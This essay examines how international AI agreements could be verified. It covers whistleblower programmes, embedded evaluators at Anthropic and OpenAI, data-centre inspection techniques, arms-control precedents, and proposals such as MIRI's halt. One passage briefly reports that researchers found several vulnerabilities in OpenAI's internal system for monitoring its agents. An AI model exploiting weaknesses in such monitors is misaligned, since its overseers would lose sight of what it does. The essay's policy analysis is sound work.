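*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that foreigners could run a whistleblower programme without the inspected party's consent, but that it would work less well. For example, regular staff interviews need that party's cooperation. These interviews give employees a routine occasion to report something, and an employee who intends to say nothing may still reveal something by accident. To protect trade secrets, the parties could limit the questions to a narrow list agreed in advance.

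Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a forbidden project, and each has a one in five chance of revealing it in an interview. Inspectors who interview 20 employees at random have about an 18 per cent chance of learning about it. If they interview 200, the chance is nearly 90 per cent. Conducting 200 interviews would be manageable at a large AI company, but these odds assume that the company does not choose the employees.

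At a weapons laboratory, the government would probably insist on choosing the interviewees, and might prepare them beforehand. Scher suggests that an interviewee's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. In a state programme, this would mean that the government under suspicion was present while its own staff were questioned. Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, which helps only if the government lets its scientists travel.

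Resident auditors would work full-time inside high-risk organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. An auditor at an AI company could ask why a team has disappeared from the staff directory, or what a computing cluster was used for last month. A government might accept an auditor at a declared laboratory, but it would be very unlikely to invite one to a site whose existence it denies. If a company serves as cover for secret work, its auditor might see only the genuine business.

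Joint attestations cost the least. A company would periodically submit a statement, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way or planned. If each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to sign a lie, the chance that at least one refuses is 41 per cent. Employees who sign a false statement could also be prosecuted, as executives who certify false accounts can be under American law. In a state programme, the signatories might lie under orders without fearing prosecution. Scher himself thinks the method would not work against a highly competent adversary.

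An unusual precedent suggests that state employees will sometimes report misconduct if the person at the top wants them to. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter, and their reports ran to hundreds of pages. Scher proposes that leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to join a covert AI project, even under orders. A leader who had approved such a project could make the same declaration, but it would give the staff a reason to doubt their instructions.

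### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who examine safety from inside an AI company, are the closest thing the industry has today to resident auditors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to let such evaluators in and give them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy that it pays directly and that already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a laboratory should do this job.

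On 15 October Anthropic also admitted six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the removals justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes this as the highest of three levels of access, which only METR had at the time. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

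METR has been willing to disagree with the companies it reviews. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's list of its reviews, in October one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI relies on such monitoring to notice what its agents do, so weaknesses in it could also delay the company's reports to governments.

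An earlier METR project shows how much outsiders miss. In a report on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR had interviewed staff and seen test results for unreleased models under an arrangement separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. Anthropic removed a lot from the published version, partly to avoid showing competitors how to go faster, and admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

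OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to an evaluator, and an inspectorate would face the same problem.

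On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they get much less access than employees. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm it. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

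These evaluators are looking for models that misbehave, and studying one training run would not necessarily lead them to discover another. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A treaty would need evaluators with a different task, and the rival government would probably have to help choose them. It would also need different rules on disclosure. Transluce, for example, is not allowed to share its results about internal-only models with the public, and a foreign government can learn least about those models by other means.

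## What inspections show and what they give away

Suppose a company runs a declared data centre with 100,000 H100e, and its government lets foreign inspectors check that nobody there trains a forbidden model. The inspectors need to learn what the chips have been doing, but the company wants them to learn nothing else, because the same machines hold its customers' data and its own unreleased models. The government would have stronger reasons to keep inspectors out of a military site.

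### Checking a declared data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, divides the inspectors' task into four questions: whether the owner really ran the work it declared, whether that work obeys the rules, whether the declared chips also did something undeclared, and whether there are more chips somewhere else. A cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If they would catch 90 per cent of violations under three of the questions but only 30 per cent under the fourth, p is about 30 per cent.

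Inspectors would first check a random sample of serial numbers to see whether the chips listed in the inventory are there. They could also compare the building with its plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do to rule out hidden rooms, and leave cameras that reveal tampering. They would then know how much computing the site could have done.

Inspectors also need an activity log that the owner can't rewrite. One tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short digital fingerprint of a file. If the owner hands over the fingerprint of a half-trained model today, it can't pass off a different model as the original next month, because the fingerprints wouldn't match. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model. The chips could also write the log. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a record of every job.

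Inspectors could check that the log is true by repeating some of the work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random, run the declared code on the declared data from the saved copy at the start of each, and see whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy. Small rounding differences prevent an exact match.

Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the company has falsified 1 per cent of them. Repeating 300 intervals chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one false one. For a run of 10^26 operations, repeating that many would occupy 1,000 H100s for about three months. If the company has falsified 10 per cent, repeating 29 intervals gives the same chance and takes the same chips about eight days.

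Both sides have to trust the machines that repeat the work. Baker and his colleagues suggest an inner room, where the inspectors supply and guard the computers, and an outer room, where the host blocks radio signals and checks what people carry out. If the inspectors use the same type of chip as the company, they risk relying on a hidden function that its maker may have built in, but imitating the chip in software would be about 10,000 times slower. A company might also construct saved copies that pass the test without having done the training, and researchers are still working on tests that would expose this.

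Even a perfect repetition shows only that the declared work is real, and the chips may have done other work as well. Inspectors would therefore estimate how long the declared work should take and how much electricity it should use, then compare those estimates with the measured time and electricity use. The estimates are imprecise because software varies in efficiency. Suppose a company's training runs at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, but the company claims 35 per cent and the inspectors can't tell the difference. An eighth of its chip time is then free for other work. With 100,000 H100e, that is about 110 million H100e-hours a year, and a run of 10^26 operations needs only 69 million.

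Network taps would give inspectors a closer view by copying a random sample of the data that passes between chips. Inspectors would compare the sample with the traffic the declared work should have generated. But tapping all of the traffic would require new networking hardware, and the taps are useless if the traffic is encrypted and the owner keeps the key.

Finally, the inspectors have to check that the declared work is allowed. For example, they may want to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The company will not hand over the model, and the inspectors will not share their questions, which contain dangerous knowledge and would let the company train the model to pass. With confidential computing, each side sends encrypted data to a protected part of a chip, which runs only a program that both sides have read and releases only the result.

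### Six layers

Baker and his colleagues group these methods into six "layers". In principle, any one layer could be enough to answer all four questions, with the others as backup. The table shows how ready they think each layer is.

| Layer | What it would show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A signed record of every job | Some features are on sale | A capable state could probably break them |
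| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Simple versions could fit existing clusters | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated computation | Whether the declared work is real and fills the hours | Needs research, new devices and trusted computers | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff know and choose to report | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
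| Interviews | Whatever staff let slip | Could start soon | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Anything spies can reach | In use already | Other countries cannot check the findings |

The security features on chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection on an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Intel counted 55 flaws in 2024 in its own security technologies and AMD's. Manufacturers can rarely repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

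The layers that depend on people also protect the technical ones, because a company can't defeat a sensor without some of its engineers knowing. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254. If AI systems take over much of this work, three of the six layers will weaken at once.

The paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it offers little against a team using eight chips.

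*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. It rates a system to detect AI emergencies as a "maybe" after five years, and expects only limited verification of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons even then.

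These are expert judgements. Harack and colleagues make deliberately cautious assumptions, namely that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that an agreement has to cover secret military uses. But the two reports are not independent, since Miles Brundage co-wrote both. The five years also begin only when someone starts the work, and the Institute for Progress is still asking the US government to start the research.

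### How much openness a state can afford

A government may refuse such inspections even if it intends to keep the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which one state can build a new weapon in secret and a second state monitors the first.

In each period, a secret project costs k and succeeds with probability s. If it does not succeed, the watchers notice it with probability t. R is the reward that the state receives for keeping the agreement, and it loses this reward if the watchers catch it or if the weapon appears. G is what it gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the agreement deters cheating if

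[s + t(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − k.

If R = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and s = 0.1, the watchers need at least a 33 per cent chance of noticing the project in each period. If the project becomes twice as likely to succeed, they need at least an 88 per cent chance. Better algorithms could likewise make a secret AI project more likely to succeed, and so raise the chance of detection that an AI agreement needs.

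Each state must be able to tell whether the other is cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies can meet it, the states need no inspectors. Otherwise the watched state has to open its sites, and inspectors may learn where its forces are weak or how to attack them. If they learn enough, their government will gain more by using the information than by keeping the agreement. The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal that much.

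Suppose that peace is worth 100 to the two states together. The inspected state could expect 39 if it threw the inspectors out and armed openly. The inspecting state would get 50 from a conflict if it had learned nothing from the inspections. If the two figures add up to more than 100, no division of the 100 can satisfy both states, so what the inspecting state would get from a conflict must not rise above 61.

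If each 10-point rise in the detection rate adds 2 points to its prospects, inspections are safe up to a detection rate of 55 per cent. The watchers need at least 33 per cent, so any rate between 33 and 55 will support an agreement. If each 10-point rise adds 4 points, inspections are safe only up to about 28 per cent, which is below the watchers' minimum, so no agreement is possible.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the states could make the inspections as thorough as they liked. This is the best theoretical argument for inspection methods that protect secrets. However, the model leaves out false alarms and assumes that perfect detection is achievable, which is doubtful for AI.

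### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

In Iraq after 1991, the United States needed inspections because it had missed so much before. But the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

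On this account, Iraq had no weapons to hide but could not safely prove it. This contradicts the older explanation that Saddam stayed vague about whether he had weapons to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman rely on work by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the older explanation and considerable evidence against it.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship takes years to build in an open yard, so spies were enough to check compliance. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It feared that France would stop believing in British protection if the French learned of the shortage. An AI inspection could be just as awkward for a government whose models are worse than its allies and rivals think.

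In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, but by 1972 better satellites had made limits possible without inspectors. Satellites were not enough to verify limits on smaller missiles on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed more limited inspections. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

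Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and a government that only wants to keep its weapons will also say that inspections endanger its security. But much of the evidence comes from internal documents, where officials had less reason to pretend.

### Where AI sites fit

The harder it is to tell a technology's military and civilian uses apart, the more closely inspectors have to look. The more widely armed forces and the economy use it, the more unrelated secrets the inspectors will see. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and both kinds of AI site seem to fall into it, for different reasons:

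| | Can outsiders tell permitted from forbidden use? | What else would inspectors see? |
|---|---|---|
| State AI site | Partly. A site with no customers invites questions, but weapons simulation and AI training can use the same chips | Military secrets, since the same machines may simulate weapons or analyse intelligence |
| Commercial cluster | Hardly. The same chips serve customers and train models, and can switch quickly | Trade secrets and customers' data, plus some military work where governments rent capacity |

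Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about military secrets and somewhat less about commercial ones. If so, governments should accept inspectors in commercial clusters more readily than at state sites, provided no classified work is done in the same building. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. That will be harder if the computing Amazon plans to build for secret government work shares a campus with commercial machines.

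Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". I find this too strong, because their forecast is mainly about military uses of AI, which inspectors could identify only by examining the systems' inner workings. Checking a limit on the size of training runs would require less access. Their data also leave out components such as microprocessors, so they include no direct precedent for a limit on AI chips.

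A technology can also become easier to inspect. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets still launched from large open pads, and American analysts could tell them apart. States could try to create a similar separation by confining large training runs to dedicated buildings.

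### Why chemists accepted inspectors and biologists did not

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the exposure of Biopreparat showed that a member could violate it in secret. In 1995 the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations, routine visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said that further changes to the text would not help.

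The American delegation argued that the protocol would catch few cheats but would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Both claims had some basis. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, so an inspector who sees one learns little about its purpose. But a drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe in the tank, and an inspector might carry it away in a sample. The government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American officials had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same.

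Negotiators also disagreed over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen restrictions on trade in biological equipment, which Western governments opposed. So the failure of the talks doesn't clearly show that the technology makes inspection impossible, although the technology probably made each of these disputes harder to settle.

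The chemical industry helped write the rules for its own inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention during the 1980s and early 1990s. Companies held practice inspections and negotiated protections for trade secrets. They wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons, which Iraq was using against Iran. American producers also lobbied for ratification because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, and they expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in exports if the United States did not join.

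The inspectors' task was also easier. The treaty lists particular chemicals and sets many of its thresholds in tonnes, so an inspector can check what a plant makes without learning every detail of the process. Armed forces used these chemicals for little besides the banned weapons, so a factory visit seldom risked exposing other military secrets.

AI companies and drug companies have similar secrets to protect, because an unreleased model, like a microbe, is very valuable and small enough to steal. But the chemical industry's experience suggests that companies may cooperate with inspections if they help design them and would lose sales by staying out. Access to advanced chips or foreign customers could give AI companies a similar incentive.

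### The inspection nobody has requested

The chemical treaty provides routine visits to declared sites and challenge inspections for suspected ones. In a challenge inspection, any member can demand a visit to any place in another member's territory. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It has no right to refuse, though three quarters of the treaty's executive council can stop a request they consider frivolous or abusive. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

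The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the treaty. In 2018, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, Britain asked the treaty's inspectorate to identify the poison, but nobody asked for a challenge inspection in Russia.

A simple calculation suggests why. If an accuser is 60 per cent sure that a site is illegal, and a visit would expose a real violation half the time, there is a 70 per cent chance that the inspectors will find nothing. That would embarrass the accuser. It would also hardly reassure it, because its suspicion would fall only to 43 per cent. The accuser might also have revealed an intelligence source and could expect a challenge in return.

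The host can limit what the team sees. It can wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting it inside the suspected site's perimeter. Under the treaty's rules on "managed access", the host may also cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. These precautions are sensible in a chemical plant, but inspectors at a data centre would be there to examine the computers. American law goes further and lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

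An AI agreement would need different rules. A forbidden computing job can stop in minutes, so inspectors who arrive four days later would depend on records that the host could no longer change. Commitments and sensors could provide these records at declared sites but not at undeclared ones, where inspectors might still find a large number of unregistered chips.

The right to demand an inspection may deter some cheating even if nobody uses it. But it deters less each time a government publicly alleges cheating and then does not request an inspection.

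### Fear of spying and demands for proof

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. He considers an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, so its rival remains uncertain. Politicians and officials in the rival country, some of whom dislike the agreement anyway, say the evidence is inadequate and demand more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

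Better monitoring can speed up this cycle, because a system that detects forbidden training can also reveal details of permitted work. An analyst might work out a laboratory's schedule or how often its chips fail by combining a series of innocent-looking compliance reports with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI could extract from records it hands over now.

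Daley supports this with reasoning and historical parallels, but nobody has tested it on an AI agreement. The 1987 missile treaty is evidence that the cycle can stop. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, and they accepted this in return for inspections that exposed less. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding their own incompetence. New technology and a political decision to accept less proof both helped.

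One reply to Daley is that privacy-preserving computation removes the reason for fear. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The parties inspected the same code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without showing the data to each other. The demonstration relied on the kind of protection Nvidia builds into its H100 chip and the chip's successors. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely today.

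Such a test can release very little information, since a pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit. A thousand answers come to 125 bytes, while a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, or 16 billion times as much, so inspectors could not smuggle a model out in their results. But a few bits can be valuable if they reveal that a military computer ran through the night before a crisis.

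The demonstration involved parties that wanted it to succeed. A state adversary would attack the hardware, and Harack doubts that today's confidential computing would survive a determined attempt by the United States or China. Each country would also have reason to distrust security features made by the other's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei.

To protect state secrets, Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both countries guard. The inspected state would hand over commitments while its chips were running. Later it would bring the original data to the neutral site, where machines would check the data against the commitments, run the tests and release only the results. This is still a proposal, and even if it worked, each country would need to know that the commitments covered everything its rival's chips had done. No calculation at the neutral site can reveal an undeclared data centre.

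Daley wants any such system to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he regards filterability against a state as conjecture. I think he is right about military sites. At a commercial cluster, existing methods may protect trade secrets well enough for a trial, especially if the company can keep its most sensitive work elsewhere under separate controls.

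Privacy technology also leaves open how much proof is enough. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat, and some of their objections will be correct. Daley suggests that both sides agree in advance on which threats to test, let independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the remaining uncertainty where it is safe to do so.

Such joint work has a precedent. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, which the two countries could begin separately or through unofficial exercises before they negotiate a treaty.

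## Which agreements remain believable when detection is weak

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, and inspections were the main obstacle. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year would be enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's official history, *Summary of Print Volume VII*. According to a chronology in TIME, the United States lowered its demand from 20 visits a year in 1960 to seven in February 1963, when the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

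The number of inspection visits a government needs depends on how many secret tests it would take to harm it. Suppose 70 tremors a year looked suspicious, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose their visits at random. Three visits would give them a 4 per cent chance of going to the right place, and seven would give them a 10 per cent chance. If five of the tremors were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 20 per cent with three visits and 42 per cent with seven.

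In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, recount that he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The negotiators still produced a treaty in ten days. It bans tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water but permits them underground, which *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from the JFK Library, explains removed the need for on-site inspections.

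Governments that cannot agree on how to check a promise can therefore make a smaller one. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and it outlasted the Soviet Union. But it hardly slowed the arms race, because both sides went on testing underground for three decades. Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising them an ambitious underground programme. Kimball and Boese add that once the most visible tests stopped, public pressure for a full ban weakened, and negotiators did not complete one until 1996. A narrow AI agreement could have similar effects, such as pushing companies from public releases towards models they use only in-house.

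### What a missed violation costs

The deterrence condition shows when a rival would lose by cheating. A government deciding whether to sign also has to consider how much it would lose if the rival cheated anyway and nobody noticed. If q is the chance that the rival tries, p the chance of catching it in time and L the loss from a missed violation, the expected loss is

q × (1 − p) × L.

If the chance of a violation (q) is 20 per cent and the chance of detecting it (p) is 30 per cent, the chance of a missed violation is 14 per cent. If the loss from a missed violation (L) is 1, the agreement is worth signing if its benefits exceed 0.14. If L is 100, they must exceed 14. Weak detection is therefore tolerable when a missed violation does little harm, which is usually the case when the honest side has not given up much.

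The table compares five possible agreements, starting with the least demanding. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence, and the halt comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The entries are rough judgements.

| Agreement | Smallest violation that matters | Could others find it in a company? | Could others find it at a state site? | How fast? | What if they miss it? |
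|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI incidents | One serious incident kept quiet | Often, through victims or staff | Rarely, unless it harms outsiders | Weeks to months | They are less prepared for the next one |
| Advance declaration of large training runs | One undeclared run | Yes, if they can check records of chip use | Only if they find the site | Probably after the run ends | They underestimate a rival's model |
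| Compute cap | One run well above the cap | Yes, with the same records | Perhaps, if the cheat has to build a new site | Months to years | They fall behind while keeping the cap |
| Plan A | Several hundred thousand hidden chips, or a secret algorithm that needs few | Chips probably, an algorithm hardly | Chips perhaps, an algorithm hardly | Years for chips | Little at first, unless the cheat has a far better algorithm |
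| MIRI's halt | A series of secret research advances, or about a thousand hidden chips | Mainly through staff | Mainly through spies and defectors | Possibly never | The cheat advances while they stand still |

### Notice, declarations and caps

The United States and China have agreed in principle to notify each other of AI incidents. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

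A government that hides an incident avoids embarrassment but gains little military advantage, so even a modest chance of exposure may keep it honest. If an AI system attacks computers in the other country, the victims may also notice on their own, although Australia learned of the Medicare breach only through an email from OpenAI. An accident inside a military network would probably stay secret. Prompt reports would build only a little trust, because a government with a secret project could report every minor incident to look reliable.

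An agreement to declare large training runs in advance would still let everyone train what they like. A company with 100,000 H100e could finish an undeclared run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and its rivals might not notice until the model appeared in a product. If the run took place at a military site, they might never notice. They would then misjudge what the other side could do, which might be dangerous in a crisis, but they would not have slowed their own work in the meantime. The declarations could also do harm if they showed two countries that they were nearly level, since that can make both cut corners.

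A cap requires more trust, because each side gives up models that it could have built. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations and a cheat wants to train a model with ten times as many. With 100,000 H100e, the run would take about nine and a half months. If watchers found such projects at the rate they found the secret nuclear sites, about 0.16 a year, they would have a 12 per cent chance of finding this one in that time. If the cheat would lose 90 by being caught, that chance would deter it only if success were worth less than about 12.

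If the cheat must first spend two years building the site, the chance of finding the project rises to 36 per cent. A company with a large declared cluster can skip the construction, but it would have to explain nine and a half months of missing chip time to inspectors. A government with an existing military supercomputer can skip this step too and may also refuse to show its records, so its project is the hardest to detect.

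Negotiators could copy the 1963 treaty by setting the cap where detection works reasonably well. A cap of 10^27 operations would be much easier to check than one of 10^24. But it would also permit much more capable models, which people who fear superintelligence may think an agreement should prevent.

### Plan A and the charge of secret cheating

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, the agreement in *AI 2040*. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while both countries keep building data centres.

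The designers argue that if China or the United States cheated in secret, the hidden project would be too small to matter and would shrink every year relative to legal research. If legal research began with 200 times as much compute as the hidden project and doubled it every year, while the hidden project added no chips, legal research would have 6,400 times as much after five years.

Critics reply that this answer depends on nobody finding a much more efficient algorithm. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover, and publish, a method that makes AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. Every covert project could then learn the method through the plan's rule that companies publish their research, and the plan's data centres would supply plenty of hardware. He would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make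 it a serious crime to pass it on. He would also have the United States and China constantly keep officials and researchers in each other's laboratories.

Another participant objected that under that alternative, both governments would learn of any such algorithm, and both can probably hide larger projects than anyone else can. Each could then run many superintelligent systems without the other knowing. The deal would survive only if each government was frightened enough to refuse to run them even though its rival might already be doing so, which takes much more fear than signing the agreement. The first commenter answered that his restrictions were mainly meant to buy time. He put the chance of human extinction within three years of such a discovery at 95 per cent, even if only the two governments had the algorithm.

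A defender of Plan A objected that limits on what researchers may tell each other would leave the public less able to judge the risks. He was open to stricter rules if governments were willing to adopt them. The scenario also describes a much longer halt, called Plan S, which one author says might even be better than Plan A.

A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, would rather restrict the supply of chips and so slow the improvement of algorithms. He thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Inspectors would have fewer chips to track, but each hidden chip would be a larger share of the world's supply. If the world had 20 million H100e instead of 200 million, and half still went to research, legal researchers would have only 20 times as much compute as a covert project with 500,000.

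The disagreement is partly about how long the agreement has to last. According to another commenter, Plan A's designers expect it to break down eventually and value it because research on controlling AI could get ahead in the meantime. If so, detection has to work for about a decade. A halt meant to last until the problem is solved might need detection to work for much longer.

### A halt with limits on research

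MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. The parties would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council and would lead a coalition to press other countries to join.

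The numbers are fairly consistent. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so one unmonitored room could not easily break the main limit, though it could pass 10^22 in 18 days. A hundred such rooms could reach 10^24 in 18 days if the owner could link them without losing any efficiency. At the designers' price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the chips for a hundred rooms would cost $50 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford.

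One secret run just above the limit might not do much damage. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and a downloadable OpenAI model took about 5 × 10^24. The smallest illegal run would produce a weaker model than these with the methods of 2025. But secret research could allow a run of that size to produce a far more capable model, and some of that research needs only a few chips. A company doing this research would have to worry that its staff might report it, while staff in a state laboratory might believe they were obeying the law.

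The designers want each side to verify compliance to its own satisfaction, since they do not assume that the parties would trust each other. The agreement would explicitly support the two governments' independent verification efforts, including intelligence gathering. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to large collections of them.

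In November 2025, MIRI's designers thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that further progress in AI could weaken it. They also acknowledged that it would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist.

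They expect governments to join because they have come to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. This answers the objection about cheating better than any list of inspection methods. A government with this belief would see a successful secret project as a disaster, so G is negative and it would keep its promise without any threat of detection. But beliefs can change. A later leader may think the danger is exaggerated, and could then gain an advantage over a rival that had made no progress for years.

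Countries outside the agreement could also undermine it. The designers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore have to look for covert projects worldwide, not just in each other's territory.

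### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that a state would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. Knowing this, neither side would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and say governments should reinforce it by improving their means of sabotage, watching each other's projects and putting data centres far from cities.

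AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that a state cannot sabotage a project it has not noticed. The state might miss a real project, perhaps because the advance came from a new algorithm and left few physical traces. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 had surprised them. The state might also see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack.

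The proposal's logic makes the second mistake likely. Suppose that attacking an innocent project does 10 units of harm, and failing to stop a real one does 100. If an attack would certainly work, a government minimises expected harm by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of guilt is above 9 per cent (10 / 110). The screening test described earlier flags about six of 500 companies, each with a 14 per cent chance of guilt. A government that followed this rule would attack all six, and on average five would be innocent.

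A state might also attack early because it expected to be attacked. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side fears being attacked because its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so each tries to strike first. If progress is fast, neither has time to wait for better evidence. The spying each side needs could make things worse, because agents who learn how far a rival has got can also steal its methods.

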